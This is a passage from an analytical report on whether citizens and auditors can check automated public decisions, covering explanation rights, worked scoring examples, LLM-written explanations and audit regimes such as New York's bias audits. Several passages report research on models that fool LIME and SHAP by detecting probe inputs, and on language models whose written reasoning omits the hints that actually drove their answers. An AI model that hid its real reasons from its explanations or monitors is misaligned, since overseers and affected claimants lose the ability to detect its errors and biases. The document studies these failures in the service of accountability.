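The directive is an instruction to departments, and the Treasury Board, not the person affected, decides what happens when a department ignores it. It also doesn't bind the office that runs federal elections. Still, automatic explanations are a clear advantage over the European approach, because a person who doesn't suspect a mistake has little reason to ask for an explanation.

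### Explaining and checking

The European and Canadian rules all require an organisation to explain its decision to the person affected. That explanation may be false, and the person may have no way of knowing. In a check, someone outside the organisation compares the decision with evidence the organisation doesn't control, and can find that the decision was wrong. Public examinability requires that any citizen be able to do this.

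A letter explaining a benefit refusal has the same weakness as the display on a Nedap voting machine, because it comes from the source whose accuracy is in doubt. But the claimant often has documents of her own, and she can do a check if the letter mentions something she can compare with them.

CK noticed a problem only because the explanation contradicted the decision. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a low score with a plausible but false explanation, she would have had no reason for suspicion.

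### A credit score with the wrong income

Suppose a public housing fund lends people the deposit for a flat if they score at least 60 points. An applicant gets:

- one point for every €50 of monthly income, up to 50 points;
- four points for each year at her current address, up to 20 points;
- 30 points for her payment record, minus 10 for each bill she missed in the past two years.

A clerk mistypes one applicant's income:

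| | Her real data | What the clerk entered |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400: 48 points | €1,400: 28 points |
| Years at her address | 1: 4 points | 1: 4 points |
| Missed bills | 2: 10 points | 2: 10 points |
| Result | 62 points, loan granted | 42 points, loan refused |

The fund could write that it considered her income, her time at her address and her payment record, and that she scored 42 when she needed 60. It could add that she would have scored 62 if she had paid all her bills. This explanation would accurately describe how the program handled her case. It would include the data the fund used and how different data would have changed the result, which is roughly what the CJEU thought might be enough. But the applicant did miss two bills, so she will probably believe that this is why she was refused the loan.

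The fund could instead write that it had recorded an income of €1,400 a month, and that with €2,300 she would have got the loan. She can compare the first figure with a payslip and see that it is wrong, and she can see from the second that the mistake mattered. This letter is neither longer nor more technical than the other, but it lets her carry out a lay check.

The GDPR also lets her ask for a copy of her data, which gives her another way to find the mistake. The CJEU treated this right as separate from the right to an explanation. She can discover the error by using both rights, but the first letter gives her no reason to. Requiring every refusal to list the value entered for each factor would largely solve this problem, and it would take little extra work because the program needs those values anyway.

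Even the better letter can't show her that a missed bill should take ten points off her score, or that the fund used only these three factors. If the program also deducted points for her neighbourhood and the fund left this out of the letter, she couldn't tell from her payslip.

### In defence of explanations

A person who has been refused a loan mostly wants the loan, and may not care whether strangers can examine the fund's decisions. The CJEU similarly said that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. So it would be unfair to criticise an explanation for not being a public check.

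The applicant is also the person most likely to notice that the income is wrong, and she might prefer the occasional error to a system in which any citizen could read her file. An explanation can also help her challenge a prediction. If the letter shows that her nationality counted against her in a fraud model, she may have a legal objection whether or not the model predicted well.

The right to an explanation is a good defence when the error concerns the facts of one person's case and she has the stamina to pursue it. CK, whose case concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month, won her first ruling in 2019. In February 2025 the CJEU sent the case back to Vienna, where the court still had to decide what the company must tell her.

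### Errors that no single letter shows

The defence is much weaker when a fault is visible only across many cases. Suppose the housing fund replaces its points with a machine-learned model, which refuses 120 out of 1,000 single parents and 80 out of 1,000 other applicants with similar finances. If it had refused both groups at the lower rate, 40 more single parents would have got the loan, but nobody can say which 40. Each of the 120 may receive an honest letter about her income or missed bills, but none of the letters would show the difference between the groups.

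The applicants could pool their letters, but this would be of limited help. If one refused applicant in twenty asks for an explanation, six single parents and four others will have letters, a difference that could easily be chance. People who got the loan had no reason to ask, so the letters also don't show how many applied from each group. To check for bias, someone needs the results for everyone or the model itself, as the researchers who found the bias in the French fraud scores had.

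An agency that receives many complaints could look for patterns itself. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where officials overrode the system, and use them to find and correct faults. A duty like this might have helped in Australia, where people won individual appeals against Robodebt while the department kept using the same method. But the records would miss everyone who never complained, and the department would be looking for its own mistakes.

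The list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted for CK would have included people who never complained. With it, she could have tested whether the company's formula was genuine. If the list had also given each person's sex or neighbourhood, she could have looked for unequal treatment, but those details would have made the people on it easier to identify. Under the CJEU's ruling, a court or the data protection authority would decide whether she could see any of it.

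## Whether an explanation lets a layperson spot a wrong decision

Suppose a benefits agency gives every claimant a fraud score and investigates anyone with more than 60 points. Everyone starts with 20 points, and the program adds:

- 15 points if the claimant moved house in the past year;
- 10 points for each form she filed late;
- 25 points if she was born abroad.

One claimant was born abroad, has moved and filed two forms late, so she gets 20 + 15 + 20 + 25 = 80 points. The agency could send her this list, which would make the score a readable model, meaning one that a person can work through by hand.

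It could also send her a feature attribution, which divides the score among the facts behind it. A popular method called SHAP starts from the average score, swaps in her details one at a time and records how much each one changes the result. Because the order can matter, it averages over all possible orders. Suppose one claimant in five has moved, one in five was born abroad, and claimants have filed an average of 0.5 forms late. The average score is then 33. Her score is 47 points higher, and SHAP would attribute 20 of those points to her birthplace, 15 to the late forms and 12 to the move.

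Or it could give her a counterfactual, such as "had you filed both forms on time, we would not have investigated you". This is true because she would have scored exactly 60.

With a score this simple, the agency has no good reason to send anything but the list. It needs the other methods for models like Rotterdam's, which has 500 decision trees, too many to condense into a letter. But the claimant then has no list to check the explanation against.

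### How an attribution can hide the factor that matters

SHAP and a similar method, LIME, work by running made-up people through the model, such as one with a claimant's birthplace but someone else's late forms. Many of these people have unusual combinations of features, so a second program can learn to distinguish them from real claimants. An agency that wanted to hide its use of birthplace could then score real claimants by birthplace and made-up ones by a harmless feature.

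In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a discriminatory model can be built to hide its bias from the explanation tools LIME and SHAP. One of their models used the records of 6,172 Florida defendants from ProPublica's study of COMPAS. It rated every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. They reported that neither tool flagged race as important for any test case. Anyone with a list of the defendants' races and ratings would have noticed the discrimination immediately.

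That trick requires deliberate deceit, but routine-looking data preparation can also make an attribution misleading. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a model unchanged and only grouped ages into 12 ranges before running SHAP. For one person in American census data, age fell from the most important factor to the fifth. An exact age of 30 may be unusual in the data, while "under 50" describes most people, so the broader category seems to explain less. Merging racial categories could reduce the apparent importance of race to almost nothing.

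Researchers have since looked for ways to detect such manipulation. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack by Slack and colleagues and presents a test that always scored the correct explanation above the doctored ones. But *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that an organisation can disguise an unfair model, even when its predictions are public, if auditors rely on explanations instead of inspecting the model. Such checks are work for experts, and a claimant who receives a list of factors can't tell whether someone has tampered with it.

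### Many true counterfactuals for one decision

A counterfactual can mislead without any tampering. The agency would not have investigated the claimant if she had:

- filed both forms on time (60 points);
- been born in the country (55 points);
- stayed at her old address and filed one more form on time (55 points).

All three statements are true, and the agency can choose which to send. She might win a discrimination case with the one about her birthplace, but the one about the forms suggests that she brought the investigation on herself.

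Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that this choice matters because people want explanations for different purposes. Someone who hopes to do better next time needs to hear about things she can change, while someone who wants to challenge the decision often needs to hear about things she can't, such as her age or sex. An organisation that fears a challenge therefore has a reason to give the first kind of explanation, and can appear helpful in doing so.

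Sending every relevant counterfactual is hardly practical. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were either white or a man, but accept her if she were both. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test combinations of changes as well as single ones, which makes 1,023 tests for ten yes-or-no characteristics.

Even an honest agency may let its software determine which counterfactual a person gets. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that very similar methods can produce significantly different counterfactuals. People may also read too much into the one they get. Someone who learns that €100 more income would have been enough will probably assume that €200 more would be too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that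 such assumptions can be false for complex models.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals they choose themselves. The claimant could enter a different birthplace and see whether the result changes, which takes no technical training. This seems much better than a counterfactual the agency picks. But cheats could use the same tool to learn how to avoid detection, and the claimant would have to trust that the agency had connected it to the real model.

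### When an odd explanation proves little

Suppose an explanation shows that a bank would have been more likely to approve an applicant if she had asked for a larger loan. That looks like a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves that such oddities mostly don't give people good grounds to challenge a decision, though many researchers have hoped they would. Even if the applicant is right that asking for more shouldn't improve her chances, the oddity shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case. The bank may still have been right to refuse the loan she asked for.

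Three kinds of evidence could justify reversing a decision. One is a wrong fact in the file that changes the result. Another is relevant information that the model never considered, such as drafts of an essay that a student is accused of not writing. The third is disagreement among equally good models. If an agency trains 100 models in the same way and they perform equally well, but 40 flag a claimant and 60 don't, then at least 40 of them must be wrong about what her data justify. If the agency had picked one of these models at random, it would have had at least a 40 percent chance of picking a wrong one.

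A claimant can understand that figure and use it in an appeal, and it is more informative about her own case than an attribution. But only someone with the training data can calculate it, so Freiesleben and colleagues want agencies to provide the figure. They also want people to be able to see the data used about them and try out alternatives.

### Whether readable models help people notice mistakes

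If explanations of complex models are this unreliable, readable models seem the obvious alternative. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used four online experiments with 3,800 participants to test whether such models help laypeople catch errors.

Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some saw its formula, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either eight features or just two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. For the main comparisons, everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms.

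In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at working out what the model would predict. But people who saw a formula corrected the price of the odd flat less than people who saw only the prediction. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, except among those who saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the flat itself.

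Readable models can still help a layperson check a decision. The model had applied its formula correctly, but the formula didn't suit the flat. The short formula made participants better at working out what the model should have produced, which a claimant needs to do to find out whether an agency added up her points correctly. It didn't help them notice that a rule fits a particular case badly. A claimant may be better at noticing this than the participants were, because she already knows what is unusual about her own life. An official who reviews a hundred files a day is in much the same position as the participants, and might benefit from forming a view before seeing the score.

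### Explanations written by language models

Agencies can now also have a language model write the explanation, which will usually read well whether or not the decision is right. The question is whether readers can tell when the decision is wrong.

Whether an explanation helps a layperson spot a wrong decision seems to depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first had 27 people solve visual puzzles. They got 37 percent right on their own and 50 percent after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation left their accuracy at 49 percent but made them more confident. In a second experiment, with 100 people, explanations again brought no significant improvement over the AI's answer alone.

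Their third experiment used logic questions from the American law school admission test, and the AI got four in ten wrong. Among the 80 participants, those who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5 percent of its errors. Those who also saw an explanation by a language model corrected 47.5 percent, still less than half, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 percent. One likely reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, so readers could check the explanation against the text.

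Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose a harder situation, in which people mostly couldn't check the answer themselves. They gave 125 high school graduates science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. There were 25 people in each group:

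| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| The AI's full written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and written reasoning persuade people without informing them. Their figures don't fully support this, since both raised acceptance of correct answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. Each percentage also comes from only about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The table does show that people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers whatever they were shown.

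Giving arguments on both sides looks promising. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw arguments for both possible answers were also more accurate when the language model had guessed wrong, although this result was exploratory. An agency could include the best case for granting the claim in each refusal, but it may not want to, because that would amount to drafting the claimant's appeal.

Showing people the evidence may help more than any kind of explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 non-experts assessed an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and could open the underlying documents with one click. Participants overwhelmingly rated the documents the most useful information, whether or not they also got an explanation. Those who got an explanation opened the documents less often, but relied on them when the explanation seemed flawed.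 These ratings don't show how many errors the documents helped people catch. Still, they suggest that a benefits letter should come with the wage record the agency used as well as a paragraph explaining it.

None of these experiments asked people to judge a decision about themselves. A claimant has more at stake than a participant's small bonus, and she knows facts about her case that no participant could. She may catch more factual errors than one would expect from these figures, though she has no such advantage in judging a prediction.

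### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated 83 percent of the one-sided arguments helpful, the highest share, compared with 57 percent for the AI's own written reasoning. But a different model wrote those arguments after the AI had answered, so they couldn't have revealed how the AI reached its answer.

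Researchers call an explanation faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. To test this, they change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the answer changes. If a language model recommends an investigation when the claimant has a foreign name, but not when the same file has a local name, then the name affected the recommendation, and an explanation that mentions only late forms is unfaithful.

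Palod and colleagues cite several studies that found such gaps. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent. Both models are nearly two years old, so these rates may not hold for the ones an agency would use today. Researchers who monitor AI models by reading their written reasoning face the same problem.

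Readers can't be expected to notice unfaithful explanations. Palod and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Sharma and colleagues, people who saw only one explanation trusted it as much when it was unfaithful as when it was genuine.

How much it matters whether an explanation gives the model's real reason depends on the decision. A refusal based on an income limit is correct if the claimant earned more than the limit, whatever led the model to it. But if an official may choose whom to investigate, late forms could be a lawful reason to investigate a claimant without being the real one. She could confirm that her forms were late and never learn that her name made the difference. Someone would have to run her file again under another name to discover that.

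### Checking explanations against the law automatically

A claimant who knows that the facts in a letter are true may still not know whether they justify the decision. Escher and Banovic tried to automate that part of the check in 2020 for online tools that tell people which benefits they can get. Henin and Le Métayer described another attempt in 2021, a system called Algocate. It produces evidence for and against a decision, but someone must first write out all the relevant norms in logical form.

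Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, use a language model for much of that work. "Neuro-symbolic" means that their system, first presented in December 2025, combines such a model with formal logic. They applied it to CalFresh, California's version of the federal food benefit SNAP:

1. OpenAI's o1 model translated the state's eligibility rules into logical statements, each stored with its section number.
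2. It then translated the reason in an agency's notice in the same way, and other software took the facts from the record of the claimant's appeal hearing.
3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together, tested whether the reason and the outcome were consistent with the rules. If not, it listed the rules involved in the conflict.

In one case, San Diego County had stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. His monthly income was $2,678.41 ($728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits), and the system used a limit of $2,082. The solver found no conflict. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla then changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the reason, and the solver reported a conflict with the income rule.

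They did the same with 50 hearing cases, testing each with its real outcome and the opposite one. The solver gave the expected answer about 98 percent of the time. It was worse at identifying the rule at fault. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and unnecessary rules, it scored 0.83 for citizenship cases and 0.51 for income cases.

The 98 percent is less impressive than it sounds because the faulty notices were artificial. Anybody can see that something is wrong with a notice that reads "your income is too high, so you qualify". Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla write that their method finds violations in explanations that look reasonable to human readers, but they did not test this with human readers. A harder test would use real notices based on the wrong limit or a missed exemption. There should be plenty of them, since Ho (2026) reports in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*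 that 44 percent of SNAP denials are incorrect.

The system also doesn't check the facts it is given, so a notice based on wrong wages in the record could still pass. Because it needs written criteria, it couldn't assess the points in a fraud score. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that it can't fully capture rules that leave room for discretion.

They expect agencies to use it before sending notices, and oversight bodies and claimants' lawyers to use it afterwards. The code is public, so an organisation like Civio could run it too. Claimants would get less from using it themselves, because its main output is the section number of a rule. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) calls transparency meaningful only if it connects with people's lives and lets them act, and a section number can't do that until someone explains the rule.

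The man in San Diego appealed because someone had told him that unemployment benefits wouldn't count as income, not because he disputed the figures. His payslips couldn't show him that this was wrong, but a better notice could have, by stating in plain language that the rules count those benefits.

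## Leaving the check to expert auditors

If claimants can't tell whether an explanation is true, a government can ask specialists to examine the system for them. The German court refused to let official testing replace the voter's own check, but it was ruling on elections. People reasonably trust experts to check bridges and medicines. An expert audit may be the only thorough check of a welfare model with 500 decision trees.

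How much an audit is worth depends on what happens at each step:

1. Someone appoints the auditor. If the agency or the developer does so, it can hire someone else next time.
2. The auditor gets access to something. This might be only the documentation, or it might include the model, its training data and thousands of past decisions.
3. The auditor chooses what to test. A test for bias between men and women would not have revealed that Robodebt's averaging was unlawful.
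4. Somebody publishes a verdict, a summary or the full method and data.
5. A bad result has consequences, or it doesn't. The agency might have to stop using the system and recheck old decisions, or it might only have to publish the result.

The timing of the check also matters. Approval before use can stop a bad system before it harms anyone, but the tester has to guess what real cases will look like. An audit during use can examine real decisions, but some of them have already hurt people. An investigation after a scandal often has the strongest powers but the least effect on the outcome. Australia's Royal Commission on Robodebt reported in July 2023, more than three years after the government gave up income averaging.

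| | Who does the checking | When | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU conformity assessment | Usually the developer | Before use | The developer may not sell the system |
| EU fundamental-rights impact assessment | The public body that will use the system | Before use | Nothing automatic |
| New York City bias audit | An auditor the employer hires | Every year | Nothing automatic |
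| Public audit office | Officials independent of the agency | Usually during use | Recommendations |
| Public inquiry | Commissioners the government appoints | After harm | Recommendations |

### What auditors can find

The housing fund's model refused 120 of 1,000 single parents and 80 of 1,000 similar applicants. An auditor with all 2,000 results could see that this gap was unlikely to be chance, because a model that treated both groups alike would produce one this large only about three times in a thousand. The auditor could then rerun the refused applications, changing only the family status, to see whether family status caused the refusals.

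Public audit offices have found faults that no citizen could have seen from outside. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms, and only three met all its basic requirements. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where crimes were likely to occur. The office responsible for identity documents could not verify for itself whether its algorithm assessed passport photographs correctly.

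New York State's comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, published a similar report in 2025 on four state agencies. The state used AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls, among other things, according to Government Technology. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* reports that none of the four agencies regularly audited its AI for accuracy or bias. BABL AI sells such audits, so it has an interest in the finding. The motor vehicles department had its own rules for overseeing AI but had exempted its facial recognition system from them.

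Audit offices don't depend on the agency for their fees, which makes them more credible than most alternatives, but they usually can't order anyone to act. The comptroller also examined New York City's use of AI in 2023, and a follow-up in 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out the recommendations. City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual list was the longest yet. That is progress, but an auditor working from such a list can still miss a system that an agency left off.

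### Europe's checks before use

Developers mostly carry out the AI Act's main check, the conformity assessment, themselves. It establishes whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), developers do their own assessments for systems that evaluate benefit claims or assist judges. An outside body must take part only for some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and mainly when the developer hasn't fully followed official standards. The developer normally chooses that body, but a public regulator does the job instead if the police or immigration authorities will use the system.

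Public bodies have a separate duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do and what they will do if the harm occurs, and then notify a regulator. This may lead an office to notice a risk it would otherwise have missed. But nobody outside the office has to approve the assessment, and the Act doesn't make the office give up the system if the risks are large.

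Neither procedure has a track record yet, because the EU has postponed the underlying rules. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by digital rights campaigners, calls the amendments a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply".

### New York City's bias audits

There is much more evidence about New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and must publish a summary. The law also covers city agencies, but most of the employers are private companies, so we can learn mainly about how compulsory audits work and little about public decisions.

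The audits compare how often a tool selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 percent divided by 50 percent, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The law requires the employer to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. Only about 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies had published one, although nearly all of them use software to process applications. Just over half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

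Even the ratios above 0.8 were often uninformative, because 83 percent of audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the example also assessed 20 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 40 of 120 women, and the ratio falls to 0.67. If it selected them, the ratio rises to 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the number of applicants with missing data. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28 percent if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

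Some of the other problems were cruder:

- One in six reports used test data instead of real applicants, and in some of them the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random.
- Employers could rely on results pooled from several companies, so a reader often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer in question.
- Without version numbers, nobody could tell whether a tool had changed between one year's audit and the next. Some employers or auditors also put the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier one.
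- One auditor declared whether tools had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool in any respect.

How often an auditor finds serious faults is one of the few things a layperson can use to judge the auditor. If one system in five has a serious fault, a careful auditor will clear 20 systems in a row only about 1 percent of the time (0.8²⁰). Such a run suggests leniency but doesn't prove it, because companies may hire an auditor only when they expect to pass, or may keep bad results to themselves.

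Laypeople have also checked whether audits exist. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool.

The city did little to find out. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state comptroller's investigation, published in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17 in the same documents. They also found that 75 percent of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the recommendations.

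New York's experience doesn't rule out effective expert audits, since the law required little and the state's auditors did expose the weak enforcement. But it took auditors to discover that the audits were poor. A job applicant who saw a reassuring summary on a company's website had no way of knowing that.

American AI companies are about to hire auditors on similarly loose terms. In December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to each appoint an external auditor by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) complains that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments,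 but the complaint seems fair. These auditors will look at the companies' own safety controls, not at decisions about citizens. A claimant couldn't learn from even an excellent report on a company's model whether a benefits office had used it correctly.

### Caputo's proposal: courts that defer to audits

Caputo wants to give American agencies a stronger reason to have their AI audited well. Judges can't evaluate a complex model. If they ask the agency for its reasons instead, they mostly find out whether it can tell a good story. Caputo therefore proposes "deference to audit", which would work roughly as follows:

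1. The agency compiles a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system it relies on. The dossier covers the system's purpose, data, accuracy for different groups, known weaknesses, monitoring, changes and contract terms, and names the officials responsible. It also records whether staff ever use their discretion to depart from the system's output.
2. Independent auditors verify that the agency has met set standards.
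3. If someone challenges a decision in court, the judge presumes that the technical side of it was reasonable.
4. The challenger can overcome this by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests missed. A general claim that AI is untrustworthy is not enough.
5. An agency that skipped the audit faces a more sceptical judge.

The auditors would work in units inside the agencies, in existing watchdogs such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and in a central office for the systems with the greatest impact. If a court found a flaw, it would often send the system back for repair and leave past decisions in place, since cancelling millions of them could harm people the flaw hadn't affected. The court might still have to cancel them if the system had systematically refused eligible people.

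An audit describes the system only on the day of the test, so Caputo adds requirements for later changes. Minor updates would need only an entry in the log. If an update significantly altered the outcomes, the reasoning or the treatment of particular groups, the agency would have to revise the dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effects. If the change in effect amended the rule that the agency applies, the agency would have to follow the same process as for amending a written rule.

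Testing particular groups separately is necessary because an average can hide a large change in one group. Suppose a model refuses 120 of 1,000 single parents and 880 of 9,000 other applicants. After an update, it refuses 160 of the single parents and 840 of the others. The overall refusal rate is still 10 percent, but the rate for single parents has risen from 12 to 16 percent.

A series of small updates could also get around the trigger. If the threshold is a change of two percentage points, five updates that each raise refusals by 1.5 points would add up to 7.5 points without any announcement. To prevent this, the agency would have to compare each new version with the last one it announced, not just with the previous version.

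New York's audits might have been poor evidence in court. If an audit brings legal protection, agencies benefit from finding a lenient auditor, and a judge who can't evaluate a model may not be able to evaluate its audit either. Caputo answers that the law would set the standards and the dossier would give challengers the evidence they need. This helps a challenger who can afford an expert, but one who can't may be worse off than today, because she would have to overcome a presumption about a document she can't understand. If a company claims trade secrets, a court might show the material only to the challenger's expert, so the challenger couldn't check even her own side's findings.

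At least the presumption would cover only the technical side of a decision. A claimant whose payslips show that the agency used the wrong income should still be able to win, no matter how good the audit was.

Caputo also says the proposal will fail unless oversight becomes cheaper relative to the complexity of what agencies do. This could happen because one audit can cover many decisions. But if the cost of auditing grows as fast as the models do, the dossier will only add paperwork.

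### Experts for both sides

Citizens who can't judge an auditor could rely on two, chosen by parties who want different results. A claimants' union could appoint one and the agency the other. If the union's expert looks hard for a fault and reports finding none, a layperson has good reason to believe the report, even if she can't follow the statistics. If the experts disagree, they may at least narrow the dispute to something she can judge, such as whether it is fair to assume that people earn the same amount every fortnight.

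Relying on opposing experts only works if both see the same material. At Seema Misra's trial, the defence's expert did not see everything the prosecution's expert saw. Both sides also need money to hire an expert. Hiring one to contest a €100 fine would make no sense, but the state could pay for one opposing audit of each system, and every claimant could use the result.

### Auditors who answer to randomly chosen citizens

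Experts on both sides might still share assumptions that other people would reject. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that standards bodies and professional communities settle political questions about AI among themselves, and that this isn't democratic control. For example, a model that rates some kinds of family as risky contains a judgment about families that data scientists have no special authority to make. Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes citizens' assemblies, as well as a branch of government separate from the executive to supervise the state's use of AI, an idea taken from the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen.

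The two ideas suggest having a panel of randomly selected citizens appoint the auditor, decide what to test and receive the report. The panel couldn't check the calculations, but it could ask who had paid the auditor before, what access the agency had refused and which groups nobody had tested. It could also decide whether wrongly accusing an honest claimant is worse than missing a fraud. The jurors in the British study weighed similar questions within a week.

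Random selection can leave out the people a system affects when they are few. If 5 percent of adults receive a benefit, a panel of 24 has a 29 percent chance (0.95²⁴) of including no recipients, so the organisers might have to reserve some places for them. Bogiatzis-Gibbons also warns that experts can capture such a body unless it hears from competing experts.

No government seems to have tried quite this for AI. The New York City Comptroller's *Report to the Mayor and City Council on City Comptroller Audit Operations* describes the closest practice in New York, which it calls "participatory auditing". The city's audit office works directly with residents, who can tell the auditors what to examine, though the auditors still run the audits.

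### Tests that outsiders can repeat

An auditor's independence matters less if anyone with the skills can redo the work. Gerchick and colleagues published their data and code, so an employer who disputes their figures can recalculate them. They recommend that future laws require a central public collection of audits, permanent copies of old ones, a standard format that computers can read, and version numbers. These measures are cheap, and with them a citizen would no longer have to rely on one firm's word, because a single critic could show everyone where an audit had gone wrong. Checking the audit itself would still take expertise.

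For public decisions, the main obstacle is that agencies can't publish real claimants' files. They could publish invented cases with the system's answers, if the cases resemble real ones more than New York's random scores did. But a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the system to pass them, so an auditor could keep half of the cases secret until after the test and then publish those too.

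Outsiders would also need to know that the tested version is the one in use, which the Nedap checksums did not reliably show. If 200 claimants volunteer their files and decision letters, an auditor can run the files through the tested version and compare the results with the letters. If the volunteers are reasonably typical and all 200 results match, the tested version and the one in use probably disagree in fewer than 1.5 percent of cases, by the same rule of thumb as for the speed camera. Each volunteer can confirm that the auditor used the right letter.

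## Checking the result instead of the process

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 89 × 97 works. The check is the same whether the person who found them used a supercomputer or guessed. The pair is a simple certificate. If a public body could attach a similar certificate to its decisions, citizens could check them without seeing the source code or relying on an auditor's word.

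Boehmer (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Algorithmic Governance*, proposes that each decision by a public algorithm come with a "verification code", an easily understood justification that holds however the software reached its answer. Published code and data help only experts, and even a fairly simple algorithm usually needs a computer to run it. The main example is participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget.

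### A budget that voters can add up

A hypothetical city has 100 units of money and ten voters. Voters 1–6 back project A, which costs 60, and project C, which costs 40. Voters 7–10 back project B, which also costs 40.

Cities usually fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. A and C have six votes each and B has four, so the city funds A and C. Six voters get everything they wanted and the other four get nothing.

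A newer rule, the Method of Equal Shares, gives minorities a say over part of the money:

1. Each voter gets an equal part of the budget, here 10 units.
2. A project qualifies if its supporters have enough left between them to pay for it.
3. In one common version, the city funds the qualifying project with the most supporters, who split the cost equally if they can.
4. The city repeats steps 2 and 3 until no project qualifies.

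A and C tie with six supporters each. If the tie goes to A, its supporters pay 10 each and have nothing left for C. The other four then pay 10 each for B, so the city funds A and B.

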